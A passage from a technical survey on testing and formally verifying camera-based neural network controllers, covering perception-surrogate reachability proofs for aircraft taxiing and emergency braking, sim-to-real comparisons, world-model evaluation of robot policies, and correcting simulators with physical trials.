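On a real robot arm, the repaired model succeeded in 58 of 75 trials and the original in 59. The repair made the layers that choose actions slightly less accurate on the demonstrations. A tester who compared the two models only on recorded data could have preferred the version that performs worse in operation.

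Performance lost to heavy pruning is harder to recover. In *SPAR* (2026), the smallest pruned model succeeded in 56.8% of LIBERO-Plus tasks after further training, compared with 84.5% for the unpruned one. A less heavily pruned version, with about 40% fewer parameters than the original, succeeded in 76 of 120 trials on a real robot. The original succeeded in 85, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

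Success rates also don't show changes in how a robot fails. According to *QVLA* (2026), quantised models tended to recover less well after missing an object, and some jerked back and forth without starting a new attempt. Occasionally a quantised model grasped an object better than the original. *ActQuant* (2026) likewise warns that a quantised model may fail in subtly different ways, especially on inputs unlike those used to calibrate it. Test results for the original therefore don't apply to the compressed version, which needs its own closed-loop tests.

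### Average agreement and missed failures

High average agreement is also weak evidence that a search using a proxy controller will find the original's failures. Suppose the original fails in 10 of 10,000 scenes. A proxy that never fails matches the original's outcome in 99.9% of the scenes, but a search using it will find none of the 10 failures.

Average action error can be just as misleading. Suppose a braking command runs from 0 to 1, and a proxy matches the original controller in 980 of 1,000 frames but brakes fully in the other 20, when the original does not brake at all. The average error is 0.02, about a tenth of the average for Synthify's programs. At 20 frames a second, those 20 frames could be the last second before a collision that the proxy avoids and the original does not.

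Re-running each counterexample on the original controller removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the proxy misses. Suppose the original fails in 10 scenes and the proxy fails in 12, with 4 scenes in common. Re-running the 12 confirms 4 real failures and removes 8 false alarms, but the other 6 scenes where the original fails go unnoticed. Synthify's refinement step does not directly address these missed failures, since it corrects the program using only false alarms.

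A tester can miss fewer failures by also re-running near misses. Suppose the proxy always keeps the taxiing aircraft within half a metre of where the original would. If the original takes the aircraft 10 metres from the centreline, the proxy must take it at least 9.5 metres away, which gives a robustness value of 0.5 or less. Re-running every trial with a value of 0.5 or less on the original would then catch all its failures among the trials simulated. A statistical bound like the one in *Bridging Dimensions* allows some runs to differ by more than half a metre, so re-running near misses may still miss failures.

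Testers can also run the original controller on a random sample of the scenes that the proxy passed. If 300 such runs contain no failure, they can be 95% confident that the original fails in fewer than about 1% of all the scenes the proxy passed. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, each using the slow controller and full rendering that the proxy was meant to avoid.

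## Formal proofs that replace the camera with an image generator

A formal proof covers every starting state in a set, including states that random runs would miss. It needs a formula for each part of the closed loop, but the camera has none. Katz and colleagues supplied one by training a neural network to produce the camera's images. A neural network is a formula, though a very long one, so existing verification tools can analyse it. Such a network is called a perception surrogate.

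### Joining the generator to the controller

The surrogate g turns the state s and a few extra numbers z into an image. These extra numbers, the latents, account for whatever the state does not determine, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. The controller u turns the image into an action, so the two together form one network:

a = u(g(s, z))

For the taxiing aircraft, this network has four inputs: the sideways position p, the heading error θ and two latents. The 128 pixels are now a layer in the middle of the network. The four inputs determine the pixel values, so a proof no longer has to consider every combination of those values.

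A verifier calculates bounds on the action for a whole range of inputs. It goes through the network layer by layer and computes an interval for each unit that is certain to contain every possible value. The intervals for the pixels come partway through, and the interval for the action comes at the end. These intervals are often wider than necessary. Suppose a unit computes x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is always exactly 0.3 less than x₁. The result is always 0.3, but a calculation that uses only the two intervals puts it between 0.1 and 0.5. Better verifiers track some of the relationships between units and split the input range into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose.

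The following example illustrates a proof about whole runs, using one of the 16,384 cells in the taxiing grid and, for simplicity, a time step of one second.

1. Take a cell of states. In this one, the aircraft is between 4.98 and 5.16 metres from the centreline, with a heading error between 0 and 0.47 degrees.
2. Bound the images, and through them the action, for every state in the cell and every permitted latent. Suppose the steering angle comes out between −4.5 and −3.3 degrees.
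3. Put the extreme values into the equations of motion. A second later, the position is between 4.98 and 5.20 metres and the heading error between −4.51 and −2.83 degrees.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps this rectangle as a possible successor. Here there are eight.
5. Do the same for all the other cells, then follow the successors. If no chain of successors from a cell leads off the runway, the aircraft is safe from every state in that cell.

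If some chain leads off the runway, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may really fail from that cell or the bounds may be too wide.

### The taxiing proof

Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. They started with a convolutional GAN, which produces good images but which most verifiers of the time could not handle, so they distilled it into a plain network with four hidden layers of 256 units. When they trained the small network directly as a GAN, it produced only images of the stretches between centreline dashes. This is a common GAN fault called mode collapse, in which the generator produces just a few kinds of image.

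The first verification results showed that the generator often drew faulty images when a latent was near either end of its range. Katz and colleagues therefore cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which made the proof easier but also meant that it covers fewer latent values.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. In the inconclusive cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, and probably has no time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

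### How loose bounds accumulate

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak traced the looseness of this method to two of its steps. Step 3 pairs the largest heading error with the largest steering angle, although the controller tends to choose a smaller angle when the heading error is larger. Step 4 then counts whole cells even if the rectangle touches only their corners, and this rounding recurs at every time step.

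They reduced the first error by analysing the controller and the physics together, which preserves the link between heading and steering. They reduced the second by chaining two or three control steps into one large network and rounding to cells only at the end. The table shows how many cells of the taxiing grid the aircraft might occupy according to each method. In the first two columns the aircraft starts from a single cell, and the last column counts the cells in the region around the centreline where it settles.

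| Method | After one step | After two steps | Final region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 18 | 55 | 661 |
| Controller and physics together | 13 | 40 | 383 |
| The same, two steps at a time | – | 25 | 240 |

The rounding matters far more in the emergency-braking benchmark, where a car must stop before reaching a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. A GAN generates a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image from the distance and four latent variables. The controller acts 20 times a second.

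Analysing one step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, even the one where the car is 60 metres away and almost stationary. The speed in that cell is at most 0.3 metres per second, so the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step. That can take it just into the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide, and the analysis must then cover every position in that cell. Rounding also resets the speed to 0.3 metres per second at each step, although the simulated car would stop within three steps even without braking. After about a hundred steps, the analysis can no longer rule out a collision.

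Analysing two steps at a time proved 384 cells safe, and analysing three at a time proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found failures in another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 unresolved. Chaining more than three steps made the network too large to analyse in practice.

Cai and colleagues then made the controller act less often. The share of unresolved cells fell from 38.7% at the original rate to 7.4% at 10 actions per second and 3.5% at 5. The slower controllers drove slightly worse, with simulations finding failures in 1.7% and 4.4% more cells, respectively. A large unresolved area can therefore be due more to the method of proof than to the controller.

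### Resolving the braking grid

Akinwande and colleagues returned to the braking benchmark at 20 actions per second. For each cell, their procedure applies a series of methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. Simulate 5,000 random starts with the generator in place of the camera. If any run ends in a collision, mark the whole cell as failed.
2. Bound the reachable states step by step, as in the taxiing proof but without rounding to the grid.
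3. Tighten the bounds, and split the cell into smaller pieces where they are still too loose.
4. Analyse several steps as one network.
5. Work backwards from the collision to find every state that could lead to it, and check that the states reachable at some intermediate step are not among them.

The table compares the results with those of Cai and colleagues. The last row uses colour images from a new generator.

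| Images | Method | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Failure found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale | New | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | New | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The new method took longer overall, but it spent about 1,030 GPU-hours on cells that Cai and colleagues had not verified and under 10 proving the 2,669 that they had. Cai and colleagues did not say what hardware they used, so the total running times are only roughly comparable. Working backwards settled 3,774 of the greyscale cells and 4,216 of the colour ones, more than all the other proof methods combined. Analysing several steps as one network, the main tool of the earlier work, settled three greyscale cells and no colour ones, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why.

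The colour result is unfinished. The procedure had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. The last fifth of the greyscale grid took most of the computing time, and if the colour grid follows the same pattern, finishing it will take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

Most of the failures have little to do with vision. At full braking, the simulated car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about v²/15.9 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s, or 25 metres from 20 m/s. By that formula, nearly a third of the grid leaves too little distance for any controller to stop in time. The failures were also found using the generator's images. Akinwande and colleagues recomputed them with more precise arithmetic but do not report running them with the simulator's own camera, so some may be spurious.

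The colour result also applies to a different controller from the one in the benchmark. The benchmark controller estimates distance with an attention network, in which each part of the image influences how much weight the others receive. Attention layers multiply quantities that depend on the image, and verifiers bound such products poorly. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the attention network with a convolutional one. To measure how much harder the original design would be to verify, they gave three networks about 10 GPU-hours each on the same part of the grid.

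| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 |
| Original-size attention network | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 |

Verifying the most accurate estimator took almost an hour per cell, compared with about five minutes for the convolutional one. An engineer who wants a proof therefore has a reason to choose the convolutional network, even though it is less accurate. Proofs are still possible for networks with attention layers. Cai and colleagues left only 7.8% of cells unresolved for a controller with such layers at 10 actions per second. But when Akinwande and colleagues used that controller's generator at 20 actions per second, the problem did not fit in their GPU's memory.

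Another option is to train the controller so that it is easier to verify. Ma (2024), in *Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following*, combined an image generator with certified training, which rewards a network when a verifier can bound its outputs tightly. Ma also used several controllers instead of one to get stronger guarantees.

### Doing without latents

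A latent lets one state produce many images, and the proof has to cover all of them. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, by Geng, Zhang and colleagues, argues for removing latents. Their generator, a deterministic world model, produces only one image for each state. They compared it with a GAN on the CARLA braking system and on the pendulum, hill-climbing car and pole-balancing tasks, using images of 96 by 96 pixels.

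In a GAN with latents, the pixel intervals were much wider. For the pendulum, they allowed the rod to appear where there should only be background. These intervals widen the bounds on the action, and the effect builds up from step to step. With the same starting states and the same verifier, the deterministic model narrowed the interval for the robustness value by a factor of 1.9 to 69.

Even without the latents, the images were still hard to bound, because a cell of states produces a range of images. Geng, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the remaining looseness came from vision by computing three tubes of reachable states: one from thousands of simulated runs, one from bounds on the physics with nearly exact action ranges, and one from bounds on everything. If the widths were 1, 2 and 5, vision would account for 3 of the 4 units of excess, or 75%. Across the four tasks, vision's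 share averaged 67% to 78%, depending on the task. It was 36% to 62% for the smallest sets of starting states and 83% to 96% for the largest.

They therefore split cells along whichever state variable most changes the controller's actions over the following steps. With a time limit of 400 seconds, this left about 1% of the starting states unresolved for the hill-climbing car and 4.3% for the pendulum. For pole balancing, with four variables and 800 seconds, it left 8.2%. The braking system also had four variables, because brake strength and the car's basic deceleration were uncertain too, and 55.6% of its starting states remained unresolved after 800 seconds. Replacing the camera removes the pixels from the search, but the computation needed still grows quickly with the number of state variables.

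A generator without latents suits pole balancing, where the position and angle of the pole determine the whole image, but it suits road scenes less well. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the variation that makes camera-based systems hard to verify. Geng, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may struggle with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

### Latents with a physical meaning

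The two latents in the taxiing generator have no units. Katz and colleagues intended them to capture effects such as the visibility of the centreline dashes, but the effect of each one was learned in training. An airport therefore can't use a proof for latents between −0.8 and 0.8 to determine the conditions in which the aircraft may taxi. In the greyscale braking benchmark, the four latents range only from −0.01 to 0.01, and nobody can say how much variation in weather or lighting that range covers. Cai and colleagues say that extensions such as wider ranges and more latents would need faster methods.

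Akinwande and colleagues instead use a physical quantity, the sun's altitude from 0 to 90 degrees, as an input to their colour generator, along with the state. The state determines the layout of the scene, and the sun's altitude can only strengthen, weaken or shift whole layers of the image. The conditions of a proof with this generator can be described in words. For example, a proof could show that the car stops in time from a given set of distances and speeds at any sun altitude.

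The sun stayed still in the training runs, but in the proof it may jump to a new altitude 20 times a second. The proof therefore covers many impossible sequences as well as the possible ones, which makes it stricter than necessary.

A named latent shows which condition the proof includes, but not whether the generator draws that condition correctly. A generator that can only adjust whole layers has limited ability to draw the long, moving shadows of a setting sun. Rain, fog and other traffic aren't in the model, so each would need its own latent and more training images. The same approach would be awkward for variation that a few numbers can't describe, such as the pattern of skid marks on a runway.

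*Abstract Rendering* (2025) offers a way to keep physical inputs without training a network to generate images from states. It starts from a Gaussian splat, a model of a scene made of many blurred, coloured blobs fitted to photographs. The method computes a lower and an upper bound on every pixel for a given range of camera positions and angles, and it can handle scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. The camera's position follows directly from the vehicle's state, so a verifier could use these bounds in step 2 of the proof. The model may still differ from the real place, for example if something has moved since the photographs were taken.

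### Images that the generator misses

All of these proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, so they do not cover the controller's response to any other image the camera might take. It is less dangerous for the generator to also produce images the camera could never take. Those images make a proof harder and may cause false alarms, but a successful proof still holds for the realistic images the generator produces.

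The camera images in the taxiing and braking experiments came from simulators, X-Plane and CARLA respectively. Even a perfect image generator would extend the proof only to those simulators, leaving open whether the result holds on a real runway or road.

Katz and colleagues adapted recall, the share of real images that a generator can reproduce, to measure what their generator misses. Exact matches almost never occur, so they count a training image as reproduced if some generated image with the same state lies within a chosen distance of it. A verifier finds the latents that give the closest generated image. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1. The distilled generator scored clearly better than the one with mode collapse, which left out large parts of the centreline dashes. In the distilled generator's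 worst match, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle.

The metric can only detect omissions relative to the training images. If those images all show dry tarmac in daylight, a generator can have perfect recall even if it never produces an image of a wet runway.

Akinwande and colleagues scored generators on images they had held out when training their own models. In the table, the pixel error is the root-mean-square difference in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

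| Task | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | New world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | New world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
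| Braking, colour | New world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The new models are smaller and more accurate, which weakens the idea that a faithful generator must be too large to verify. But the braking comparison probably overstates their advantage in accuracy. They were trained on images from the same collection of runs as the test images, whereas the training images for the braking GANs are unpublished and may show different scenes. The colour model also received the correct sun altitude for each test image, while the GANs had their latents set to the middle of the range. For taxiing, where all the generators were trained on the same collection of images, the accuracy gap is smaller.

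Pixel-based scores are also a poor guide to how the controller will respond. Julian and colleagues steered the taxiing aircraft off its path by changing each pixel by at most 0.028, which is less than the best taxiing generator's typical error of 0.032. Their changes all pushed the steering in one direction, so a generator's errors would normally do much less harm. But a low pixel error cannot rule out a harmful pattern. High recall cannot rule one out either, because changing all 128 pixels by 0.028 moves the image a distance of only 0.32.

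A bound on the controller's response would be more useful. Suppose that for every picture the camera can take in a given state, the generator can produce one that changes the controller's steering angle by at most 1 degree. Widening the steering range in step 2 by 1 degree at each end would then make the proof valid for the camera too. In the earlier example, the range would become −5.5 to −2.3 degrees and the number of successor cells would rise from 8 to 18, so the proof would be harder but might still succeed. None of these groups has established such a bound for every image.

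Some of their evidence does concern the controller. Katz and colleagues found that the network's estimates of position and heading had similar errors on simulator and generated images, and that runs from nine starting positions looked similar with either. Geng, Zhang and colleagues trained their generator to produce images that lead the controller to the same action as the true image. The resulting action errors were 1.6 to 16.9 times smaller than with the GAN.

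An earlier version of their paper also added a statistical margin, as *Bridging Dimensions* does for distilled controllers, based on how far runs with the generator strayed from runs with the simulator's camera. With this margin, the share of successful starting cells that the method could certify fell from 96% to 94% for the hill-climbing car, from 93% to 65% for the pendulum, and from 85% to 13% for pole balancing, where small errors grow quickly. The current version drops this step, limits its claims to the system with the generator, and leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

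Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, but say their method can still analyse whole sets of states, which simulation and testing cannot. Akinwande and colleagues likewise say that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera, and propose training on real camera images next. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes a step in that direction. The researchers took a generator trained on CARLA images and trained it further on data from a one-tenth-scale car with a front camera.

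## Comparisons with physical vehicles and robots, and road records

Only physical trials can test whether results from generated or simulated images hold for the real machine. These trials are slow and expensive, so most comparisons include few of them.

### Replaying simulated failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests with a real self-driving car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. From laser scans and photographs they built a simulated copy of part of the site, including the cracks in the road. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. They fixed the starting positions and the pedestrian's path and speed, which left three scene parameters: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before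 hesitating, and how long they hesitate.

The falsification tool VerifAI sampled combinations of these parameters, simulated each one and computed its robustness value. The researchers then chose representative safe and unsafe cases and ran them on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track.

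These percentages could come from counts as small as 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. If there were only 8 trials, the true share of simulated failures that carry over could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths.

The 6.7% of "safe" cases that proved unsafe on the track may matter more than the false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 simulated scenes fail. At the rates Fremont and colleagues found, about 31 of the 50 would be real failures, but so would about 63 of the 950 scenes that passed. A tester who took only the counterexamples to the track would find about a third of the real failures. The actual numbers would differ, because Fremont and colleagues picked their cases deliberately rather than at random, but re-running only the counterexamples would still miss failures, as it does with a proxy controller.

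The car and the pedestrian followed similar paths in simulation and on the track, but the smallest distance between them differed. Even repeated simulations of one test case gave slightly different results, because the driving software is not deterministic. A case near the pass/fail limit may therefore pass once and fail the next time without any fault in the simulator.

All three parameters concern how the pedestrian moves. Testers could also change the weather and the time of day in the simulator, but this search did not vary them, so the results give little evidence about failures that depend on what the camera sees.

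### A small car and its simulated copy

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, studied failures caused by images. They tested three lane-keeping networks, including DAVE-2, on the Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale electric model car, and in its own simulator. They gave the simulated camera the same field of view, focal length and other settings as the real one and calibrated the steering so that both cars turned by the same angle for a given command. The track had no other traffic.

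The physical car does not record its distance from the middle of the lane, so Stocco and colleagues trained a network to estimate it from the camera images. The training data were simulated frames with known positions, which the image generator CycleGAN had redrawn to look like real ones. The physical measurements therefore also depend partly on a learned model, though the researchers checked its estimates against positions marked by hand.

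The steering commands for individual images were statistically indistinguishable between the two settings, but the paths the cars took differed significantly. A tester who compared only single predictions would have concluded that the simulator was a faithful substitute.

The researchers then altered the images and ran 642 simulations. Some alterations were corruptions, which degrade an image without aiming at a particular error, and others were adversarial changes designed to mislead the network. Corruptions caused more failures, and worse ones, on the physical car than on the simulated one. The reverse was true of adversarial changes. Simulated images were much easier to attack, and the resulting failures did not correlate with those on the real track.

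The simulator understated one kind of failure and overstated the other, so no single correction factor could correct both errors. The result is also relevant to searches that alter pixels. The search that steered the taxiing aircraft off its path ran entirely in a flight simulator, and its failures may be harder to reproduce through a real camera.

Simulation was still useful for deciding what to test. Stocco and colleagues estimated each network's uncertainty by running it many times with random units switched off and measuring how much the steering command varied. They found that choosing physical tests by the uncertainty seen in simulation could halve the number needed.

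### Testing robots inside generated video

Robotics researchers have begun to replace the simulator with a world model that generates video in response to the robot's actions, to test a controller in closed loop without a robot or a hand-built scene. In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) warn that better-looking images or more accurate predictions on recorded data do not necessarily lead to safer closed-loop behaviour.

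The most encouraging result comes from *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which compared controllers' scores in a world model with their scores on RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robot trials. Eight controllers acted inside the world model for 30 seconds at a time, starting from the first camera images of real trials, and a vision-language model graded each of the 4,186 resulting videos from 0 to 5. The controllers' scores in the world model and on RoboArena had a correlation of 0.989. The comparison took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

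That is strong evidence that a world model can tell good controllers from bad ones. A tester looking for failures needs to know something else, namely when and how a given controller fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested seven world models on this with three questions:

- Does the controller fail for the same reason as in the reference environment? They distinguish planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one.
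- Does it fail at the same stage of the task?
- Does a small change to the scene turn success into failure in both environments?

Most of the reference runs took place in two conventional simulators. In the larger set, called RoboTwin, five controllers each attempted 20 two-armed tasks 50 times, for 5,000 runs. The researchers also ran the simulator a second time and compared the two sets of results to see how much they would differ by chance alone.

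For the third question, they moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and looked for neighbouring positions, angles or sizes between which the success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They fixed 60 such pairs in advance and measured the success rates again with new random seeds, so that luck in the selection runs would not distort the comparison. The table gives the RoboTwin results. In the last three rows, a world model scores only if it predicts the right direction of change, so predicting no change counts as wrong.

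| Measure | Seven world models | Simulator run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs (percentage points) | 15.9 to 33.5 | 6.1 |
| Correlation of controllers' success rates | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of the stages at which controllers fail | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Right direction when an object moves | 49% to 69% | 100% |
| Right direction when an object turns | 26% to 59% | 95% |
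| Right direction when an object changes size | 29% to 76% | 100% |

The world model with the best correlation for success rates, 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for failure stages. In a task that involved arranging blocks by size, one controller failed in 66% of its runs while grasping the small block and in 16% while putting a block down. In the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have tried to improve how the controller puts blocks down, when it failed more often at grasping the small one.

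The world models also understated how much changes affected controllers' success rates in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). These comparisons are not independent, since all seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. In one case, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut a controller's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points.

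A falsification search inside such a world model would have little gradient to follow, and if the drop is too small, it may never find a failure.

Some errors were pessimistic. In LIBERO, the other simulator, the six world models got the direction right in at most 17.5% of cases for any kind of change. When the researchers turned a book from 40 to 50 degrees, the success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 70%, but three of the models predicted 0% at both angles. A search for failures inside such a model would find them everywhere, and most would be spurious.

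Zhang and colleagues also made 400 reference runs with a physical robot, the G1 humanoid. Four versions of a controller each tried to sweep up trash and to collect clothes, 50 times per task, and succeeded in 28% to 78% of the runs. Six world models predicted the frequency of each failure type, with average errors of 9 to 24 percentage points. A2World best reproduced how the versions differed in sweeping, with correlations of 0.51 for failure types and 0.47 for stages, but its correlations for collecting clothes were −0.21 and 0.05. Correlations based on four versions are very noisy, and the researchers did not repeat the physical runs to measure how much the results differ by chance. They tested small scene changes only in simulation.

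The *RoboWorld* and *WorldFailBench* results conflict less than they seem to. Jeon and colleagues compared overall scores, which average over many tasks and environments, and found that agreement improved as they added trials. Zhang and colleagues computed correlations within single tasks. If a world model overestimates success in one task and underestimates it in another, the errors partly cancel in the overall score but remain in each task's score. The model can therefore rank controllers correctly overall even when it is wrong about where each one fails. The studies also used different world models and different ways of judging success.

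### Predicting success when the robot fails

World models learn mainly from recordings of successful demonstrations, so their training data shows few objects slipping, tipping over or being pushed aside. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by comparing five pretrained models with a baseline that repeats the first frame for the whole video. On simulated grasps, many of which failed, the best model's error in predicting the object's motion was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline.

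Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, looked for the same fault on a physical robot arm and tried to repair it. Their method, CureWM, works as follows:

1. Take a successful demonstration, such as picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere.
2. Alter the actions from some point onwards, for example by opening the gripper too early, and vary the size of the alteration.
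3. Carry out the altered actions on the robot and record whether they succeed. A small alteration may do no harm.
4. Train the world model further on the failures and successes together with ordinary demonstrations.

The world model's training data then includes examples in which the same situation leads to different outcomes, depending on the action. With ordinary demonstrations alone, the model could fit its training data perfectly without using the action, because each situation comes with only one action and one outcome.

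For the cup task, the researchers trained one model on 90 failed replays, 24 successful ones and 31 unaltered demonstrations, and a comparison model on the demonstrations alone for the same number of steps. They then made 30 failing action sequences from demonstrations that neither model had trained on, and tested both models on them in two rounds of 15. They counted a prediction as success-like if the code of its last image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure.

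The comparison model made success-like predictions for 27 of the 30 failures, the repaired model for 10, and a second model repaired in the same way for 12. In the first round, the repaired model's average score fell sharply for failing actions but hardly changed for successful ones, so the repair had not simply lowered its scores for all actions.

Three people who did not know which model had produced each video also judged the first round. They thought 8 of the 15 failures looked like successes before the repair and none did afterwards. The measure based on distances between codes gave 13 before and 6 after. The improvement is therefore probably real, but that measure exaggerated how often the models predicted success.

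The simulated results are more mixed. On one set of tasks, the share of failing actions that the model rated as likely to succeed fell from 80% to 30%, and it ranged from 30% to 43% over four training runs. In the main run, however, the share of successful actions that the model rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it rated almost every action as a failure, including 99% of the successes.

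Xu and colleagues also compared two kinds of failure as training data. The model separated good actions from bad ones far better when trained with 140 failures made by altering demonstrations than with 140 recorded from a controller. The average gap between its ratings of successful and failing actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the recordings. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as when the failures happened, and the test failures were altered demonstrations, which probably favoured the first set.

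It is unclear how widely such repairs generalize. Repairing the model for cups did not clearly help with cubes, and only 53 of the 484 failures in the main simulated test came from demonstrations that were entirely new to the model. A tester who knows which mistakes to stage can train a world model on them, but must again choose the conditions in advance.

Zhao and colleagues simulated their mistakes instead, recording about 62,000 grasps, many of them shifted, rotated or closed at the wrong moment. Further training on a selection of these, with extra weight on the parts of the image where the gripper meets the object, cut one model's error in predicting object motion by 28%, and by 35% for objects not included in the training. The same training made another model, DreamDojo, worse at predicting how objects move. The researchers also tested the retrained models on 300 recordings of real failures,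 where the first model's images became slightly more accurate. That test measured only image quality, so it doesn't show whether the model predicts the motion of real objects better.

### Catching failures while the robot works

A world model can also monitor a robot in operation without a list of dangerous conditions, which is useful when nobody can write one. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes such a monitor for a two-armed robot that handles cables. An existing network from Nvidia compresses the camera images to short codes, and a world model predicts the next codes and its own uncertainty. The monitor raises an alarm when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction, as in *Bridging Dimensions*.

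The monitor detected 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters, and clearly beat simpler statistical methods. The researchers tested it on a simulated block-pushing task and on recordings of the cable robot. Because the monitor relies on uncertainty, which rises in unusual situations, it may miss a mistake the controller makes in a situation that looks familiar.

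*Foresight* (2026) trains a separate detector to recognise failures from a world model's predicted codes, using only a success-or-failure label for each past run. The detector worked in three sets of simulated tasks and on a real robot, especially in long tasks. Its alarm threshold limits false alarms only if the robot works under conditions like those of the calibration runs. The world model is also slow, which the researchers expect to be a problem for tasks that need quick reactions, which would include braking for a pedestrian.

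### Correcting a simulator with a few physical trials

If a simulator is wrong in a consistent way, a few physical trials can measure the error and correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They run some tests both on the robot and in the simulator, and many more in the simulator alone. With Y for a real score and F for the simulated score of the same test, the estimate of the robot's average performance is

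average of F over all tests + average of (Y − F) over the paired tests

Suppose the simulated scores average 0.70 over all tests. In the paired tests, the robot averages 0.50 and the simulator 0.65, so the simulator overestimates the score by 0.15 and the corrected estimate is 0.55. The method also gives an interval that contains the true average with a chosen probability, however inaccurate the simulator is, as long as the paired tests are a random sample.

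A bad simulator makes the interval wide, though. The correction is useful only if Y − F varies less from test to test than Y does. The variance of Y − F is

Var(Y) + Var(F) − 2 Cov(Y, F)

which is smaller than Var(Y) only when the covariance exceeds half of Var(F). If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, this means a correlation above 0.5. A simulator whose predictions are only loosely related to reality adds more noise than information.

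Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and used up to about 2,100 further objects in simulation only. One controller had learned to pick up a tomato and was tested on the other objects. With 60 paired tests and 700 extra simulated ones, the correlation was 0.72 and the interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method used over 25% fewer robot trials than an equally narrow interval would have required without simulation.

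For a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and physical trials alone gave narrower intervals than any version of the method. The simulator was the same, but the remaining tests were all fairly easy, and it could not predict the small differences between them.

A saving of a fifth to a quarter is useful but modest next to the thousands of simulations that a falsification search uses. SureSim also estimates an average, which is the wrong quantity for rare failures. If a controller fails in 1% of environments, the chance that 60 random physical trials contain no failure is 0.99^60, or 55%. The correction would then have no information about whether the simulator reproduces that failure. Badithela and colleagues propose choosing the physical trials where the simulator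 and the robot are likely to disagree most. This would suit a search for failures better, but they have not yet tried it.

### Recalls and investigations

Researchers choose the conditions in all these experiments. Crash records from public roads, where nobody chooses the conditions, can be used to check roughly whether a tester's list of scene parameters would have included the condition that mattered in a crash.

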